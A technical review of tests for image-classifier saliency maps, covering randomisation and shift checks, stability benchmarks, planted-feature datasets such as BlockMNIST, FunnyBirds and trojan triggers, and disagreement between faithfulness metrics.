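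Binder and colleagues accept that a map should depend on the weights, but they recommend using the test only to decide whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. That seems right, but Guided Backpropagation still fails. Its maps stayed the same even when every layer was random, so trained layers can't explain the similarity.

Such failures also have a mathematical explanation. Adebayo and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, cite a proof by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf about methods that change the backward pass so that positive signals accumulate. Passing a signal back through a layer multiplies it by a matrix, and the product of many matrices without negative entries tends to turn every starting signal into the same pattern. For example, multiplying (1, 0) five times by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) gives (122, 121), and starting from (0, 1) gives (121, 122).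 When the signal reaches the pixels, it therefore depends very little on the top layers.

### Smoothed and entropy-based versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two repairs. The first averages each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, and randomises the network from the bottom layer up. On ImageNet, this greatly raised the similarity scores of gradient-based methods but hardly changed those of Guided Backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on a VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on a ResNet-18. Noise had therefore made the gradient methods look better on the test, but it didn't account for most of the difference between methods.

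The second repair drops similarity measures altogether. Hedström and colleagues sort a map's scores into bins and compute the entropy

ξ = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of scores in bin *i*. The test result is the relative rise in entropy when the whole network becomes random:

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

The result is the relative rise in the map's entropy when the network is randomised, so a rise from 2 to 3 gives 0.5. A higher result is better, because a random network's output is less certain and a faithful map should become more disordered. Hedström and colleagues tried ten methods on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and ImageNet. No method was consistently best, and none reached the entropy of completely random scores.

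This version avoids the bias towards noisy maps, but a histogram doesn't record where the scores are. If randomisation moved all the credit from a dog to the grass and kept the same set of values, the result would be zero, the same as for an unchanged map.

*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies the entropy version to classifiers of satellite and aerial scenes. It also uses a test without randomisation, which compares the maps for two different classes of the same image. These maps ought to differ. The test measures their similarity with SSIM, so it also gives noisy maps an advantage.

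### The constant-shift test

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues proposed a test on MNIST in which the map should stay exactly the same. They add a constant shift *m* to the pixels and adjust the biases of the first layer to cancel it. A unit in that layer that computed *w*·*x* + *b* gets the new bias *b* − *w*·*m*. All hidden units and logits then have the same values as before, and only the encoding of the images has changed.

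The toy classifier with score 2*x*₁ + 5*x*₂ shows what can go wrong. It gives the image (1, 0) a score of 2. Subtracting 1 from every pixel, so that white is 0 and black is −1, changes the image to (0, −1). The adjusted classifier computes 2*x*₁ + 5*x*₂ + 7 and still gives a score of 2.

| Method | Original encoding | Shifted encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2 and 5 | 2 and 5 |
| Gradient times input | 2 and 0 | 0 and −5 |
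| Integrated gradients, reference numerically zero | 2 and 0 | 0 and −5 |
| Integrated gradients, reference black | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |

Gradient times input fails because a pixel value of zero now stands for white. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT pass if the user shifts the reference along with the pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP pass if the fill for masked regions is defined as a colour rather than as the number zero. Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM pass because they depend on the hidden units, which haven't changed.

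The shift can also differ from pixel to pixel. If it is *m*ᵢ at pixel *i*, gradient times input gains an extra term, *m*ᵢ times the gradient, so someone could use a drawing as the shift and make traces of it appear in the map without changing any predictions.

It is debatable how serious this failure is for methods that use a reference. A user who leaves the reference at zero after the shift has changed the comparison and is now measuring how the image differs from a white one. The test is better at catching software that treats zero as "no information" regardless of what zero represents in the input. Guided Backpropagation also passes the test, which shows that a pass is little evidence that a map reflects the network.

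### Small changes to the image

Max-Sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed together with infidelity, asks how much a map can change when the image hardly does. It is the largest value of

‖*A*(*x* + δ) − *A*(*x*)‖

over all changes δ up to a chosen size, where the bars stand for the length of the difference between the maps. Lower is better. A program can't try every possible δ, so it tests a few random ones and keeps the largest result. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used five, which probably misses the worst case.

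The measure detects jumps like the earlier one for ReLU(*x* − 10), where a slight increase in the input raises the gradient times input score from 0 to 10.1. Integrated gradients has no such jump. The measure also gives larger values to methods whose scores are on a larger scale, so testers need to put the maps on a common scale before applying it.

In one comparison, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) ranked 17 methods on Max-Sensitivity. Gradient times input came fourth, Guided Backpropagation fifth, LIME 16th and Kernel SHAP last. LIME and Kernel SHAP probably ranked low largely because they use random sampling, so their maps can change even when the image doesn't.

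A stable map can still be useless, since one that always marked the centre of the picture would have a Max-Sensitivity of zero. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured the Max-Sensitivity of integrated gradients on an Inception network. It was 0.289 for the trained network, 0.289 after they randomised the top layer and 0.318 after they randomised every layer. The explanations were therefore almost as stable for a network that had learned nothing as for the trained one.

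Max-Sensitivity also doesn't account for changes in the network's prediction. If a small change to the input switches the prediction from "wolf" to "husky", the map ought to change too, but the measure still penalizes the method for it.

### FASS: only pairs with the same prediction

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, fix this by discarding every pair of images whose top predictions differ. Their benchmark, FASS, applies five changes to each image: a 15° rotation, a 20-pixel sideways shift, a 50% increase in brightness, random noise and strong JPEG compression. They used about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO (photos of everyday scenes), with three convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

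For each remaining pair, they average three measures of agreement between the maps. These are SSIM, the rank correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the overlap between the 100 highest scores in each map, divided by the number of scores in either list. These are the ImageNet averages, with the rank correlation converted back to its usual scale:

| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 100 | FASS score |
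|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.93 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.21 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.681 | 0.14 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.16 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

The order was the same on all three datasets, and Grad-CAM came first for every combination of dataset and network. For integrated gradients, the correlation between the pixel rankings before and after was only 0.21, so Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar are too generous in describing the ranking as largely preserved. They report the correlation as 0.603, on a rescaled measure where unrelated maps would get 0.5. The overlap of 0.060 means that roughly 11 of the top 100 scores were the same before and after, which is still far more than chance would give among 150,528 values.

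The rotation makes these numbers hard to interpret. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compare the maps position by position and don't describe rotating the second map back. A 15° rotation moves a pixel 100 pixels from the centre by about 26 pixels, so a fine-grained map that followed the object perfectly would score badly. The same movement is less than the width of one cell in Grad-CAM's 7 by 7 grid, and Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar themselves suggest that the coarse grid absorbs local changes. Grad-CAM may therefore score higher more because of its low resolution than because it explains the network better.

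The LIME software cuts a changed photo into new superpixels and draws new random copies, and both steps add variation to any real change in the explanation. It also gives all the pixels in a superpixel the same score, so the choice of the top 100 pixels is partly arbitrary.

The reported figures also have problems. Across all the networks and datasets, an average of 34.5% of predictions survived the noise and 30.9% the rotation, but only 1.0% survived the compression, 0.8% the brightening and 0.1% the shift. Networks trained on ImageNet usually keep far more of their predictions after a 20-pixel shift, so a processing error seems possible. The paper gives an average of 63.3% for ImageNet alone, but that average would be only 41% even if ImageNet had the highest reported rate for each of the five changes. The overall Grad-CAM score for ImageNet, 0.722, is also below 0.790, the lowest score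 the paper gives for any single network.

The order of the methods may well be right, since the gaps are large and repeat across datasets, but the exact scores deserve little weight. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar found that geometric changes disturb maps more than changes of colour or brightness, but they acknowledge that this mostly compares rotation with noise, because so few pairs were left for the other changes. They also included no control, such as an edge filter, which ignores the network completely and would show how much of this stability a method can get from the image alone.

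## Images with a known right answer built in

People who build their own test images can choose which pixels indicate the label, for example by stamping a logo on every photo of one bird species and on none of another. But a network might learn to tell the species apart by plumage instead, and then a saliency map that ignores the logo is correct. Testers therefore first have to show that the classifier relies only on the planted feature.

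Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on photos of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal, and they expected a correct map to mark only the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found that this test had not shown that the network relied on the background. A network they trained on the same data did well on the backgrounds alone, on the animals alone and on both together, so a map that marked the animal could also have been right.

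A network can also use the absence of a feature. Suppose one class has a watermark along the top edge and the other has it along the bottom. A network could use only the top edge and predict the second class whenever the watermark is missing there. A correct map for the second class would then mark the empty strip at the top instead of the visible watermark at the bottom. Cutting out an object can leave a clue too, because a dog-shaped hole still shows that the photo contained a dog.

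### A digit beside an empty block

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built the BlockMNIST dataset by stacking two 28-by-28-pixel blocks in random order. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other, the null block, holds a square with two diagonals in every image. A ResNet-18 and a small fully connected network both labelled 99.99% of the test images correctly. Painting the null block black left almost every prediction unchanged.

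The plain gradient marked both blocks, even though only one contained the digit. In a second version, BlockMNIST-Top, where the digit was always on top, the gradient marked only the digit. Shah and colleagues call the fault in the first version feature leakage, because the map for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images.

An example with five-pixel images shows how this happens. In each image, one pixel is 1 or −1, the others are 0, and the sign is the label. A classifier that adds up the pixels is always right. For the image (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), its gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), so the map doesn't show which pixel determined the label. Shah and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen in a ReLU network with one infinitely wide hidden layer, even if it separates the classes by the largest possible margin.

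The gradient correctly measures sensitivity here, but not what each pixel contributes. Gradient times input gives the right answer, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), but only because the other pixels are zero. In BlockMNIST, the null block contains ink, so its pixels are not all zero. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation also marked both blocks there, although the evidence for these methods consists of pictures rather than scores.

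Occlusion, which covers one small patch at a time and records how the output changes, also marked the null block. This makes me doubt that the networks ignored the block completely. Suppose blacking out the block lowers the logit for "0" from 12 to 9, while the logit for "1" stays at −12. The prediction stays the same, even though the block contributed to the logit that the map explains. Shah and colleagues report that the predictions didn't change, which doesn't rule out this kind of contribution.

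Leakage largely disappeared in networks trained to withstand adversarial perturbations, which are small pixel changes chosen to cause mistakes. In these networks, the gradient marked only the digit.

Shah and colleagues found the same contrast on ordinary images with a retraining test called DiffROAR:

DiffROAR(*k*) = accuracy with only the top *k*% of pixels kept − accuracy with only the bottom *k*% kept

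DiffROAR compares new networks trained on the top-ranked *k*% of pixels with new networks trained on the bottom-ranked *k*%, so a random ranking scores zero on average. It ranks pixels by the absolute value of the gradient, which avoids the original ROAR's problem with signs. ResNets trained normally on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet still scored below zero when *k* was less than 40%, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful to a new network than those with the smallest. Networks trained against perturbations scored above zero on all four datasets tested. DiffROAR shares ROAR's main weakness, which is that the retrained networks may use different features from the original. BlockMNIST was designed partly to avoid this problem.

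### Objects pasted on scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) made features matter more to one network than to another, without fixing exactly how important each feature was. They cut out objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them at random positions on scenes from ten classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, producing 1,000 images for each of the 100 combinations. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene.

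| Test images | Accuracy of object network | Accuracy of scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object on scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Zhou and colleagues object that the networks never trained on such altered pictures, so a low accuracy could be due to the pictures being unfamiliar. But the two low figures would be close to 10% for any network, because a scene with no object gives no clue to the missing object's class. The high figures are more informative because they show that each network can do without the part that is irrelevant to its task.

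Yang and Kim then compute three scores, using only positive attributions:

- Model contrast is the average credit on the object in the object network minus the same average in the scene network. It should be large.
- Input dependence is the share of images in which the scene network's map gives the object less credit than it gave the scenery underneath. Random regions score about 50%.
- Input independence is the share of images in which adding a dog-like patch that leaves the logits nearly unchanged also leaves the region's credit within 10% of its earlier value.

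Grad-CAM had the best model contrast of the pixel-scoring methods. It also did best on the other two scores, along with the plain gradient, which had a low model contrast. Most other methods, including integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation, gave the dog-like patch much more credit in over 80% of images.

The last result is weaker evidence against the methods than it appears. An optimisation program adjusts the patch until it barely changes the logits, and it could do so by making parts of the patch cancel each other out. If one half raises a logit by 3 and the other half lowers it by 3, a method that reports +3 and −3 is correct. Discarding the negative scores leaves only the +3, which makes it look as if the method had assigned importance to a patch with no effect.

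Another experiment varied how many of the ten scene classes contained the same dog, from one to all ten. When only the bamboo forests had dogs, the dog was a good clue, and removing it lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When every scene had one, removing it lowered accuracy by only about two points. The importance Grad-CAM assigned to the dog closely followed these drops, while the importance Guided Backpropagation assigned to it hardly changed.

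### A mark that alone predicts the label

Zhou and colleagues changed labels at random so that a network would need the planted feature to predict them accurately. They collected 1,200 photos each of several bird species and paired species that a network easily confuses. They kept each photo's label with probability *r* and flipped it otherwise, then added a mark to every photo whose new label was positive. A network that ignores the mark has an expected accuracy of at most max(*r*, 1 − *r*). At *r* = 0.5 the labels are random, so this limit is 50%.

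A network could still exceed the limit by luck. If its expected accuracy is at most *p*, the probability of getting at least *m* of *N* test photos right is at most

Σₙ C(*N*, *n*) *p*ⁿ(1 − *p*)^(*N*−*n*), summed from *n* = *m* to *N*

Each pair of species has 200 test photos. The probability of getting 190 right by guessing (*p* = 0.5) is about 10⁻⁴⁴, so a network with 95% accuracy must be using the mark.

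The marks were a blurred border, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of noise and a text watermark. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of absolute credit that fell in the region where the mark could appear. They included photos without the mark because a network can also use its absence. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks with *r* = 0.5 and kept the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy. For these networks, the share should be close to 100%.

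None of the five methods reached that consistently. Gradient SHAP did best, putting on average 69% of the credit in a region covering 40% of the image, where a uniform map would put 40%. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME did worse. The methods often found the clue more easily when it was the presence of a watermark than when it was the absence of one. LIME, for example, can cover a watermark but can't add a missing one.

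As a network's accuracy rises during training, it must be relying more on the mark. Only SHAP's credit for the watermark rose consistently with accuracy. This was also the only case in which more visible marks consistently got more credit, which limits its use for finding artefacts that people haven't noticed.

For *r* above 0.5, the bird and the mark both help, and Shapley values give a standard way to divide the credit. A perfect network has an accuracy of 1 with the mark and 0.5 with no information. Let *a* be its accuracy with only the rest of the photo. Averaging over the two orders in which the mark and the rest of the photo can be added gives the mark a credit of ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − *a*)], out of a total gain of 0.5. Its share is therefore 1.5 − *a*, which is at least 1.5 − *r* because *a* is at most *r*. At *r* = 0.8, the mark should get at least 70% of the credit. SHAP's credit for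 watermarks fell as *r* rose, as expected, but its credit for the other marks showed no such trend.

### Birds with removable parts

The tests so far use images with a region that matters and a region that doesn't. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measure how much each of several parts matters. They rendered 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, in 50,000 training images and 500 test images.

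The program can render the same bird without its beak, so removing the beak leaves no blank area to fill in. Removing parts also doesn't cause a distribution shift, because half of the training images had a random number of parts missing. For those images, the network learned to give equal probability to every species that matched the remaining parts.

Hesse and colleagues remove one part at a time and rank the parts by how far the logit falls. They compare this ranking with the credit that the map gives each part. A separate completeness score, unrelated to the completeness property of attributions, combines two requirements. The parts that the map marks should be enough to identify the bird, and removing them should change the prediction. The map should also leave out parts and background objects that have almost no effect. Here are the results for a VGG16, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer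 (ViT), with the first score converted to an ordinary rank correlation:

| Method | Rank correlation, VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT | Completeness score, VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
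| LIME | – | – | – | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Integrated gradients and LIME found the parts that matter well, but no method ranked those parts well on the ResNet-50. LIME has no correlation score because Hesse and colleagues treat its map as a list of marked regions without scores. They count the missing results as zeros, which lowers LIME's overall average to about 0.3. The zeros reflect how they used LIME, since its slopes could have supplied a ranking.

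The low correlations may be partly due to the test rather than the methods. The 50 species use only a small share of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so two or three parts can be enough to identify a bird. If either the beak or the tail is enough, removing one of them hardly changes the logit, as in the capped sum, so single removals understate the importance of both. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking assumes a network that handles each part separately.

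### Triggers planted in an ImageNet network

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted faults in a ResNet-50 by altering and relabelling a small number of ordinary ImageNet photos, then training the network for two more passes over the data. The network learned 12 triggers, or trojans, each of which makes it give a particular wrong answer. Its accuracy on clean photos fell by 2.9 percentage points.

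Four triggers were patches of 64 by 64 pixels, which cover about 8% of a photo. One, a smiley face, made the network classify 95.8% of photos as "bullfrog". The other three worked 92% to 98% of the time. Four image styles, such as wood grain, worked 82% to 100% of the time, and four natural objects, such as forks, worked only 31% to 43% of the time. These rates are a direct check that the network uses the trigger.

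Casper and colleagues then applied 16 attribution tools to this network and a VGG-19, using photos containing a patch, and measured the correlation between each map and the area the patch covered. Most of the tools struggled to beat an edge detector. These were favourable conditions, because a person using the tools would already need a photo with the trigger in it.

A faithful map can still have a low correlation. The network may recognise the smiley by its mouth alone, but a map scores higher if it fills the whole square. One patch, a green star, works only on photos of wallets, so a correct map would also mark the wallet. These problems make the absolute scores hard to interpret. A map that leaves part of the patch unmarked may still be faithful, but an edge detector also leaves part of it unmarked, and it has no access to the network.

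### Do maps mark whatever stands out?

Planted marks are often easy to see. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanation methods give a mark credit for that reason alone. They trained convolutional networks on 9,600 photos of cats and dogs, using three versions of the data. In the first, a translucent watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it was on half of each, so it gave no clue to the label. The third had no watermarks.

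The first network did use the watermark. It ranked a random dog photo as more dog-like than a random cat photo with probability 0.92 on similar photos, but 0.79 when the watermark was balanced. The network trained on balanced data stayed at about 0.89 on all three versions.

The maps barely reflected this difference. All three kinds of network gave the watermarked area about twice the average credit per pixel when the watermark was there, and about average credit when it wasn't. The table shows how much of the variation in this ratio two factors explain, for the networks trained on the first two versions:

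| Map | Explained by watermark in the test photo | Explained by training data |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (two variants) | 67% and 70% | 3% |
| Edge filter | 39% | 0% |
| The photo's own pixel values | 51% | 0% |

The last two rows are controls. Clark and colleagues conclude that visual prominence drives the maps much more than what the network has learned.

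They also reversed the pixel encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark colours. The pictures and the edge filter's output stayed the same, but the watermarked area got less credit than before in most of the integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP maps. For integrated gradients, this follows from the formula if the reference stays at zero, which now means white. Part of the result may therefore come from a careless choice of reference.

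A more general objection is that Clark and colleagues know whether the watermark predicts the label, but they don't measure how much each network's output changes when the watermark is removed from a photo. A network that has never seen a watermark may still react to one, and its performance did fall slightly on watermarked photos, so some of the credit the maps give the watermark could be faithful. They also tested only one kind of network and didn't include the plain gradient, Grad-CAM or LIME. Even so, a highlighted watermark in these maps was almost no evidence that the network had learned to use it as a clue, though many people would read it that way.

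### Pixels that help by cancelling noise

The balanced network might use the watermark in another way, by detecting it and correcting for how it changes the colour of a dog's fur. Pixels that carry no information about the label but help the network correct for distortion in other pixels are called suppressor variables. The 12 "uninformative" features in Hooker and colleagues' toy dataset were suppressors.

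Two pixels are enough for an example. Let the label be the sign of *s*, which is 1 or −1, and let *n* be random noise unrelated to it:

*x*₁ = *s* + *n*, *x*₂ = *n*

The second pixel alone doesn't help predict the label. But *F* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *s* is always right, so the best classifier gives the second pixel a weight of −1. If *s* = 1 and *n* = −3, the image is (−2, −3) and the output is 1. Integrated gradients with a zero reference gives the pixels scores of −2 and 3, so only the second pixel gets a positive score. Setting the second pixel to zero changes the output to −2, which is wrong.

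Clark and colleagues regard crediting suppressors as misleading. They cite a proposed rule that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label. Someone who sees a highlighted watermark may assume that the network treats it as a sign of "dog" and retrain the network to ignore it, which could make the network worse. A biologist may mistake a suppressor for a cause of disease. Clark and colleagues add that methods score better on deletion tests when they credit suppressors, because removing a suppressor lowers performance.

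The argument for crediting suppressors is that the classifier uses them. A map that gave *x*₂ a score of zero would hide why the classifier fails when that pixel is missing. This is the earlier distinction between being true to the model and being true to the data. I think crediting a suppressor is correct in a map that explains one network's decision, but the credit does not mean that the pixel predicts the label by itself. A separate statistical test of each feature against the label can settle whether it does, and Clark and colleagues describe methods that combine such tests with a trained model.

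Suppressors also make the right answer less certain in the label-flipping test. A network can better detect that the centre of a photo is darkened by comparing it with the surroundings. The surroundings don't predict the flipped label, but they show how bright the centre should have been. A faithful map could therefore put some credit outside the marked region, so requiring 100% of the credit inside it may be too strict for this mark.

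### Pointing games and photo grids

Localisation tests use ordinary photos and treat the position of the labelled object as the right answer. The pointing game measures how often a map's highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. The rest of the map doesn't affect the score. On ImageNet, a random pixel would hit the object about a third of the time. A map that always marks the centre would probably do better, even though it doesn't use the network.

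An object's outline or bounding box shows where the object is, but not which parts of the image the network uses. The tests in this section establish what the network must use by changing the images or labels. Localisation tests don't make these changes, so when an explanation highlights an area outside the object, the method may be wrong or the network may be using that area.

Photo grids, such as the mosaics of Fresz and colleagues, use a whole photo as the target, so highlighting the background within that photo no longer counts as a mistake. But the grids can differ from the network's training images, as Hesse and colleagues also note.

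Yona and Greenfeld avoid this problem by training on pairs of photos. They treat the correct map as known because the network can reach high accuracy only by attending to the relevant photo and ignoring the other. The network does seem to need the relevant photo, but it could also use the other one, because each pair always combines a photo from a group that determines the label with one from a group that doesn't. For example, a network that recognises a baboon, which is in the second group, on the left could use that to locate the relevant photo on the right. The network's accuracy was about 77%, so it may also have used the wrong photo some of the time.

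### Are planted features too simple?

A watermark or a cartoon beak is simpler than the mixture of fur, shape and background that identifies a husky. Yang and Kim accept that a good score on pasted objects doesn't guarantee that a method works on natural photos, but they argue that a method which fails an easy test will probably fail more difficult ones. Hesse and colleagues make a similar case for artificial birds, and recommend using them alongside tests on natural images. They also tried textured parts and real backgrounds, which hardly changed their results.

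I find the reply convincing only when the planted case is easier in every way that matters to the method. A smiley face on a photo probably qualifies, since it is compact, visible and decisive. A slight blur around the border is harder for LIME because it has no outline for the superpixels to follow, and a method that misses it might still find a dog's head. One design detail can also change the result a lot, as with BlockMNIST, where the same methods mostly passed once the digit stayed in one place. Ordinary MNIST digits are centred, so leakage may be less of a problem there than in photos, where the position of objects varies.

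Good scores need more caution than bad ones because, as Clark and colleagues point out, planted features that stand out can give a good score to a method that only marks prominent things. They call for benchmarks whose planted features blend into the image. Until those exist, comparing a method with an edge filter is an easy way to find out how much of its score comes from prominence.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a method before using it on a real network. The developer trains a second network that is guaranteed to use a known feature, then checks whether the method marks that feature. A hospital worried about timestamps on its X-rays could plant timestamps in those same X-rays, which would make the test much closer to the real case.

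## Whether a ranking of methods holds across datasets, networks and scores

Most of the tests so far used one or two datasets and a few networks, and each research team chose its own settings, so nobody can combine the results into one ranking. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues) lists the settings of 15 earlier papers, only three of which checked whether results agree across settings. For example, the paper that introduced integrated gradients used ImageNet and a single network, while the one that introduced DeepLIFT used MNIST and DNA sequences.

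Larger benchmarks run the same methods on many datasets and networks, and rate the resulting maps with many measures, such as deletion, Sensitivity-*n* and infidelity. Across these benchmarks, the measures often contradict one another. Results differ on how well a ranking carries over to a new dataset or network.

### Eight datasets and a random control

Gevaert and colleagues used datasets with three image sizes. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST have greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN have colour images of 32 by 32. ImageNet, Caltech-256 (objects) and Places-365 (scenes) have photos of 224 by 224. They took 256 correctly classified images from each dataset and compared every method with random pixel scores. Their preprint covers 14 methods, and the published version of 2024 lists 17, adding XRAI and two variants of Grad-CAM.

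Besides the usual measures, they included two that this report has not yet described. Minimal subset deletion counts how many top-ranked pixels the tester has to remove before the predicted class changes. For impact coverage, the tester pastes a small patch designed to change the network's answer onto the photo, then selects as many top-ranked pixels as the patch contains. The score is the number of pixels in both the patch and the selection, divided by the number in either. If the patch has 1,000 pixels and 500 of the top 1,000 lie on it, the score is 500/1,500, or 0.33.

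Gevaert and colleagues trained a small convolutional network for the smallest images and a ResNet-20 for the mid-sized images, and used a ResNet-18 for the photos. A difference between MNIST and ImageNet may therefore come from the images, the network or both.

### How to read the statistics

In the preprint, Gevaert and colleagues compared each method with the control using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test ranks the differences between the two on each image by size, then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. If the differences on four images are 5, 3, −1 and 2, their ranks are 4, 3, 1 and 2, so the positive total is 9 and the negative total is 1. A method no better than the control would have similar totals. The test suits measures with a few extreme values because it doesn't assume a normal distribution.

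The published version uses a paired t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error. It also applies a Bonferroni correction, a stricter significance threshold that accounts for the greater chance of a false positive when many methods are tested. It reports effect size as Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

With 256 images, even a small advantage over random scores can be statistically significant. The t-value is 16 times *d*, so a *d* of about 0.2 is enough even after correcting for 17 methods. If the differences are normally distributed, a method with that *d* beats random scores on only about 58% of images. The charts rescale *d* to give the best method on each measure a value of 1, so they don't show whether even that method has a large effect.

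Gevaert and colleagues compare two methods by the share of images on which one does better than the other. This measure is easy to understand but ignores the size of the difference, so a method that did slightly better on 60% of the images and much worse on the rest would still come out ahead.

Krippendorff's alpha measures whether the ranking of the methods stays the same from image to image. The calculation treats each image as a judge who ranks the methods:

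α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement between the judges, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. α is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are random. With many images and no ties, α nearly equals the average rank correlation between pairs of images. If one image ranks the methods A, B, C and another ranks them B, A, C, the correlation for that pair is 0.5.

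A low α doesn't make the average ranking unreliable. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how well the averages from two separate sets of *N* images would agree:

*N*α / (1 + (*N* − 1)α)

For α = 0.1 and *N* = 256, the result is 0.97. The benchmark could then reliably identify the method that is best on average, even though the rankings for two photos would barely agree. The average is therefore a poor guide for someone interpreting a single map, who needs to know which method works on that photo.

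### From MNIST to ImageNet

On MNIST, most methods beat the random control on nearly every measure, so MNIST does little to separate good methods from mediocre ones. The results changed on Fashion-MNIST, which has images of clothes instead of digits, even though the image size and network design were the same. The Grad-CAM family, Guided Backpropagation, deconvolution, SmoothGrad and VarGrad did significantly worse there than the other methods.

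On the two CIFAR datasets and all three sets of photos, coarse methods did better on some measures and fine-grained ones such as DeepLIFT did better on others. For instance, coarse methods tended to score higher on impact coverage, which counts the whole patch as important even if the network responds to only a few of its pixels.

DeepLIFT, Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP beat the control on every measure on SVHN, where the images are as small as those in CIFAR-10, so image size alone doesn't explain the split.

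Deep SHAP beat DeepLIFT on most ImageNet photos, but on MNIST, DeepLIFT won on most images for almost every measure. On CIFAR-10 the difference was much smaller. The choice of reference image may explain the reversal, though Gevaert and colleagues did not test this. DeepLIFT's single dark reference suits MNIST, where most pixels are background, while Deep SHAP's averaging over other digits adds ink where the image has none. In photos, a method that uses a single-colour reference overlooks pixels of that colour, so averaging over several references helps.

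Even whether a method passes or fails a test can depend on the dataset. Gevaert and colleagues ran the weight-randomisation test on all eight datasets. They counted a method as failing if the absolute rank correlation between its maps for the trained and random networks exceeded 0.2. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed on every dataset, while the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients passed on all of them. XRAI passed on MNIST, the only dataset its designers had used for this test, but failed on others, possibly because its segments stay the same when the weights change. Results also depend on the cut-off, which Gevaert and colleagues lowered to 0.05 in their worked example for ImageNet.

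### Measures that contradict each other

Deletion, Sensitivity-*n* and infidelity are all meant to measure faithfulness, so a map that does well on one should usually do well on the others. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) tested this on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, using a convolutional network with 86% accuracy. It compared the absolute gradient, gradient times input, Deep SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation), with an edge detector as a control.

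They deleted up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, starting with either the most or the least relevant. They also changed 100 pixels one at a time and correlated each pixel's score with the resulting change in the output, which amounts to Sensitivity-1 on a sample. The table gives α for the four methods without the edge detector:

| Measure | Average colour as fill | Random colours as fill |
|---|---|---|
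| Deletion, most relevant first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Deletion, least relevant first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| One pixel at a time | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Including the edge detector raised the highest value to 0.48, because it ranked more consistently than the real methods. Values below 0.65 are often considered unreliable. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that average results poorly predict how the methods will rank on future images. This conclusion holds for individual images, but their averages over 10,000 images had very narrow confidence intervals.

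The average rankings depended on how the test removed pixels. When it removed the most relevant pixels first, gradient times input ranked highest if the fill was the average colour, and Deep SHAP ranked highest if the fill was random colours. When it removed the least relevant pixels first, the order reversed, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition ranking highest and gradient times input last.

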